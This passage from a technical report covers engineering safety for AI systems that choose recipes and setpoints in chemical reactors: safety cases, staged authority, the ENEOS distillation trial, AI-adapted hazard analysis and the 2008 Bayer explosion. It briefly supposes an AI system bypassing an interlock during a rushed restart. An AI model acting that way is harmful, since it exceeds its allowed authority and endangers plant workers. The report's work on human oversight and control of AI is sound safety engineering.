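None of these texts sets a test for an AI system that sits outside the safety function and chooses recipes. They give no way to measure how far a recipe can change before the old trip limit stops being valid, and they don't specify how many trials to run after retraining. In a large plant, hazard analysis and change control can fill much of this gap if people apply them to the recipe as well as the equipment.

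Fewer standards and regulations apply to research laboratories. Laboratories usually hold far smaller quantities than those that trigger process safety rules, and the EPA does not count substances used in a supervised laboratory toward a site's total. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in the process industry, and a laboratory bench with only a heater switch has no such system to assess. British law covers laboratories under the same general duty as any other workplace.

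The OSHA rule for American laboratories, 29 CFR 1910.1450, requires a chemical hygiene plan and mainly concerns exposure to harmful substances. In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers in an explosion. The supervisors had set a verbal limit of 100 milligrams for an energetic compound, but the students had made about 10 grams. The Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the OSHA rule was not designed to deal with physical hazards such as explosions.

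That rule also requires the plan to state which operations need the employer's approval before they start, which would suit a self-driving laboratory. A laboratory could list any AI-written procedure that exceeds a set quantity, uses a new combination of reagents or runs unattended, and build the same limits into the software that releases jobs to the robot. The employer decides which operations to list, so a laboratory can comply without mentioning AI in its plan.

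## Giving an AI system control in stages

No regulation sets a pass mark for an AI system that chooses recipes but is not part of the safety function, so the company has to make its own argument that the reactor will be safe. In hazardous industries such as nuclear power, companies often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for an AI system that advises operators on one recipe does not cover the same system once it writes setpoints or the recipe changes. The company can therefore start with a use that is easy to justify and extend the case as it gathers evidence.

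### A safety case for one reactor

A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can check. For the semi-batch reactor in the earlier examples, the top claim might be that the chance of a burst is below 1 in 1,000 per year while a named version of the AI system sets temperatures between 78 and 82 °C and feed times between eight and nine hours.

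| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every permitted recipe stays below 120 °C after a cooling failure | Calorimetry at the corners of the range, with a highest MTSR of 97 °C | A catalyst batch less active than the samples |
| The AI system cannot leave the range | An orifice plate on the feed and range checks in separate software | A second route to the setpoints |
| The cutoff works when needed | Proof tests and failure rates | A bypass that someone left on |
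| The reactor needs the cutoff no more than once in ten years | The operating record | Two demands within a few months |
| Operators can stop the AI system and finish the batch safely | Timed drills | An operator who has not run a batch by hand for two years |
| All of this stays true | Change reviews and version control | An unannounced update from the supplier |

With the PFD of 0.0088 calculated earlier and one demand every ten years, the cutoff would fail in an emergency about once in 1,100 years, which only just meets the target. Two demands in quick succession would therefore put the case in doubt, even if the cutoff worked both times.

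People are most tempted to leave out the last column, but without it a safety case can easily become a collection of favourable results. The first draft of a safety case is probably best used to identify which aspects are hard to assure, as Adelard did in the example cases it wrote for a 2023 research project on AI in the British nuclear industry.

### Five stages of authority

*Process safety in the era of AI* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) outlines a route from shadow operation to advice to controlled execution, with indicators such as response delay and the cost of false alarms. The review is mainly about AI that spots leaks, sorts alarms or reads incident reports. A system that sets feed rates needs more steps within the controlled execution stage, because each time the range of rates it can set is widened, the heat the reactor might release can increase.

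| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Events that force a step back | Who approves entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: the AI system calculates settings that nobody uses | Simulator tests with faults, and a one-way data link | An unsafe proposal | Process engineer |
| Advice to operators | At least 30 shadow batches without an unsafe proposal | Operators accept a bad proposal planted as a test | Plant manager and process safety engineer |
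| Closed loop, narrow limits | Hardware-in-the-loop trials, calorimetry and operator drills | A trip, a bypass or an unexplained deviation | Plant manager, after an independent assessment |
| Closed loop, wider limits | A new fault matrix, any extra interlocks and a year's record of demands | As above, or more demands than the case assumes | The same people, after a new hazard study |
| New recipes | Calorimetry, a trip limit and a check of the emergency response for each recipe | Measured heat or accumulation above the prediction | The hazard study team, recipe by recipe |

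Thirty shadow batches without an unsafe proposal show only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one batch in ten would contain one. Shadow operation also doesn't test how the AI system responds to the results of its own settings, because the reactor follows the operators' settings instead. A controller that would let reactant build up over three hours can look sensible if the operators' feed rate keeps the accumulation low.

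In the advice stage, the main uncertainty is whether operators check what they approve. The plant can test this by occasionally inserting a proposal that they should reject, such as the nine-hour feed at 50 °C, while software blocks it from reaching the reactor. If operators accept it, their approval adds little protection and the plant should not rely on it.

When the AI system operates within narrow limits, the reactor's safety depends mostly on those limits. At 78 to 82 °C with an eight-hour feed, the system can do little harm, but it also can't improve much on the original recipe, which took nine hours. This stage is still useful because it shows how often a reactor under the AI system's control needs its cutoff.

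Wider limits might run from 75 to 85 °C with a minimum feed time of six hours. The earlier model then gives a maximum MTSR of 107 °C, or 113 °C if the control thermometer reads 5 °C too high. Both figures depend on the feed stopping as soon as the coolant or the stirrer fails, so the plant would first have to install the low-flow trip, the stirrer interlock and the second feed valve, however well the AI system had performed within the narrow limits.

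Heat data from earlier batches no longer apply when the solvent or a reactant changes, so the AI system should go back to only giving advice for the first batches, even if it has run another product well.

Moving up a stage should require a meeting, but a single operator should be able to move the system down by pressing one button, without having to justify it first. The control system should also step down by itself when one of the listed events occurs. A safer default is then to close the feed until an operator has checked the accumulation, because freezing the last setpoints is not enough and could keep a fast feed running. Someone has to find the cause of the step down before the AI system moves up again, because a month without problems proves very little.

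### The Yokogawa trial

A distillation column in Japan went through a similar progression. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, it purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, then part of the chemical company JSR. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an ENEOS manager says the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

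The preparation took about 17 months. Yokogawa (2022) describes how the companies built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained a reinforcement-learning controller in it. They checked the controller against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the valves, through the existing control system, only after these checks. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had a plan in case the AI system malfunctioned.

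The controller ran the column for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Yokogawa reports that the product met its specifications through rain and snow and that people had to do little more than monitor. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. The system used 40 percent less steam than manual control, and the same model kept working after the plant had modified its equipment.

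In a later, larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents took over the removal of acid gases in three phases and now control it. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial savings of 10 to 15 percent in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent in power, with a detailed evaluation still under way. On November 17, 2026, Yokogawa (2026) announced a version of its CENTUM control system with AI control.

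The trial is good evidence that a learned controller can run real equipment through changing weather, and the order of its preparatory steps is worth copying. It is much weaker evidence that such a controller can safely run an exothermic reactor. The heat in a distillation column comes from outside, so closing the steam valve removes the cause of the boiling. In a reactor, the energy may already be in the vessel as unreacted material. Instruments can measure the liquid level in a column directly, but the accumulation of unreacted material in a reactor has to be calculated.

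The running time is also short. Using the calculation in the earlier section on reliability, 840 hours without a failure is only enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that failures occur less often than once every 280 hours, or about 12 days. A full year without a failure would extend this to about four months. The announcements do not give the number of trips or operator takeovers, which a safety case for a reactor would need.

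### Hazard analysis adapted to AI

Before each new stage, the plant has to look for ways the AI system could cause an accident. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) adapts four established methods for this purpose and tries them on a self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. Chambers works for the UK Health and Safety Executive, but the proposal is not official policy.

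In a **hazard and operability study (HAZOP)**, a team normally applies guide words such as "more" or "less" to each part of the process. Chambers adds words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The vehicle might misinterpret a shiny floor as open space. A reactor's AI system might misinterpret a falling temperature as spare cooling capacity when the reaction has stalled, and increase the feed rate. Drift could occur if the cooling jacket fouled over several months while the AI system still controlled the reactor based on the jacket's original performance.

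In failure-mode analysis, the team scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. An AI system that underestimates accumulation might score 10 × 3 × 8, or 240. The total can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. In Chambers's vehicle example, a planning fault that causes poor routes and erratic movements has a severity of 7 and a total of 168, while an attack on the sensors that hides a real obstacle has a severity of 10 but a total of 160. A plant should therefore deal with every failure that could burst the reactor, whatever its total.

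A **fault tree** works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In Chambers's tree, poor training data appears in two separate branches. Similarly, in a reactor, a wrong figure for the adiabatic temperature rise can affect both the recipe and the trip limit. If the recipe and the limit each had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, both would be wrong in 0.25 percent of cases. If both depend on a single figure that has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 5 percent, which is 20 times as high.

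In a layer-of-protection analysis, the team multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by each protection's probability of failure on demand. Chambers starts with one navigation error in ten years, and four protections reduce this to one collision in a million years, a tenth of the target frequency. According to the worksheet, the first protection, an anomaly detector, may share training data with the AI it monitors. Two of the others, a remote override and an emergency stop button, both depend on an operator noticing the problem. Leaving out the detector and counting the operator only once gives one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target frequency.

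Suppose an AI system controlling a reactor causes an emergency once a year. A software filter and an operator each fail to stop it one time in ten, and the cutoff fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, an accident happens on average once every 10,000 years. If the filter uses the same wrong accumulation estimate as the AI system, an accident happens once every 1,000 years. If the operator also has too little time to act, it happens once every 100 years.

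Chambers left hardware faults out of the exercise and calls the adapted methods only an initial step. Chambers also warns that reassessing a system periodically, or after certain events, can miss risks that change over time. For a gradual problem such as a fouled jacket, the plant needs continuous monitoring as well as a repeat of the study.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

The residue treater accident mentioned earlier, in which staff bypassed safety devices during a start-up, happened at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on August 28, 2008. No AI was involved, but the plant was starting up with a new control system, as a plant would after installing an AI system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes how several small departures from the procedure together led to the accident.

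The residue treater was a 4,500-gallon (17,000-litre) vessel that destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by decomposing it in hot solvent. As with a slow semi-batch feed, little methomyl could accumulate, because at 135 °C it decomposed as fast as it arrived. Operators had to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, then circulate and heat the solvent before opening the feed. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the temperature and circulation were high enough.

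Some operators said the heater could reach only about 130 °C. They had become used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the feed a few degrees early, letting the heat of decomposition raise the temperature the rest of the way. This had worked because the vessel already held hot solvent. On the day of the accident, the vessel was nearly empty and unheated when an operator opened the feed at about 4 am. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

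Problems elsewhere in the unit had raised the methomyl concentration in the feed from the usual 22 percent to as much as 40 percent. The staff did not review laboratory results from an earlier point in the process, which showed concentrations up to eight times the permitted level. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed was open.

That evening the contents warmed from about 65 °C to 141 °C in less than four hours. The heater's steam valve was closed and all the heat came from the reaction, but the operator believed the heater was working. A pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 pm. The operator suspected a blocked vent, sent two colleagues to look, and switched to full cooling. The vessel exploded at 10:33 pm, and both colleagues died.

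### Bypasses, training and restarts

A bypass on such a reactor should need approval from someone outside the shift who understands the reaction. At Bayer, supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome protections. The AI system should never be able to set a bypass. Any bypass should expire automatically and appear on the main screen and in the shift handover. While it is active, the AI system should return to giving only advice, because its safety case assumes a working cutoff.

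A bypass that operators need at every start-up is a sign of a design fault, in this case an inadequate heater. The bypass can also contaminate training data. A model trained on this unit's records could have learned that opening the feed five degrees early was normal, without learning that the practice depended on a vessel full of hot solvent.

Bayer had formally trained operators when it installed the same control system on a neighbouring unit. Managers assumed this experience would carry over, so training for the methomyl unit was mostly informal. But some displays used new units of measurement, and operators stuck paper conversion sheets to the console. Before an AI system takes control, operators should practise on a simulator of their own reactor, with the screens they will use and faults that make the AI's output wrong.

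A restart needs hold points that neither the operators nor the AI system can skip. On the residue treater, these would have kept the feed closed until the solvent level, circulation, temperature and a laboratory result had each been confirmed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the review before the start-up had marked some items complete when they were not, so a second person should check the equipment itself. After a long shutdown, the AI system should begin in shadow operation, because start-ups are rare and its training data probably include few of them. If the pressure rises for no known reason, nobody should go to the vessel to investigate.

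### Model updates as plant changes

Bayer's new control software contained an undocumented change to the temperature control. Shortly before the explosion, the software closed both valves and stopped the circulation when it switched from heating to cooling. The Board concluded that full circulation would not have saved the vessel. But the fault shows that a software change can alter a plant as much as a new pipe can, so a model update deserves the same review as a new pipe.

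| Change | Where the AI system restarts |
|---|---|
| Screen layout or data logging | Same stage, after a check by operators |
| Retraining on new data | Shadow |
| New objective, sensor or prompt | Simulator, then shadow |
| New version of a language model run by a supplier | Simulator, then shadow |
| Modified reactor with an unchanged model | Advice, after a new hazard study |

The last row applies even to a robust model. The ENEOS controller kept working after changes to the plant, but nobody could have been sure it would without checking.

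The plant can speed up the shadow stage by replaying data from past batches through the old and new versions and examining every case where their outputs differ. It should keep the old version ready to restore. If a supplier runs the language model, it may change or withdraw a version on its own schedule, so a plant that cannot lock the version should keep the model at the advice stage.

### Can operators still take over?

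Many plans for AI control depend on an operator stepping in when something goes wrong. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) say that in many cases the main difficulty is detecting the problem. An AI system in a situation it was not trained for may not raise an alarm, so the operator has to recognise the problem from the process itself. They cite research showing that people understand and monitor a system less reliably as it becomes more capable and complex. A manual override is also not independent of the AI system if both run on the same hardware.

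Operators can also lose practice. The ENEOS operators used to make adjustments about 96 times a day. After a year of automatic control, an operator may have made almost none, and a new employee may never have learned how. The AI system also handles the easy cases, so the ones that reach an operator will be the hardest.

An operator can take over only if there is enough time. If cooling fails at the end of the two-hour feed, a person has almost no time to notice and act. With the nine-hour feed at 50 °C, the mixture takes 81 minutes just to reach the trip limit, which is long enough to call an engineer. An automatic response therefore has to cover the fast cases, and the safety case should rely on an operator takeover only for the slow ones.

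To keep that claim true, operators could run one batch in ten by hand within the narrow limits and practise failures on a simulator every few months. During a handover, the screen should show the accumulation, the MTSR and the AI system's last few changes. Markussen and colleagues consider a deep understanding of the process more important in most cases than knowing how the AI works, so most of the training time should probably go to the chemistry.

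### The case for AI control and the case for people

Bayer's staff were tired, distracted and short of information, conditions in which software has an advantage. Software could have compared every laboratory result with its limit and kept track of the open feed valve through the shift change. Yokogawa argues that its controller improves safety by preventing human error and reducing operators' mental stress. Steadier control may also mean that the cutoff is needed less often and fewer people are near the vessel. These safety gains are plausible, but the published benefits are savings and lighter workloads, and it would take many reactor-years to show a lower accident rate.

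The Bayer case also supports ordinary automation more than it supports AI. A simple temperature interlock would have kept the feed closed, but people had switched it off. An AI system used in the same rushed restart could have made things worse if its instructions allowed it to bypass the interlock.

The case for keeping people involved is that they can notice problems where nobody has installed a sensor, and can stop a batch because something looks odd, without having to say which limit it breaks. At Bayer, operators opened a centrifuge and found no methomyl crystals, a sign that something had gone wrong earlier in the process. They noticed the sign but wrongly concluded that the unit was not making any methomyl, a mistake the laboratory results would have corrected.

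These arguments suggest different jobs for AI systems, simple trips and people. An AI system can be better at steady adjustment, and a simple trip is better at reacting within seconds. People should keep the job of approving recipes, bypasses, restarts and each increase in the AI system's authority, because these decisions allow time for thought and can undermine every other protection. This works only if the person deciding can refuse without being blamed for lost production.
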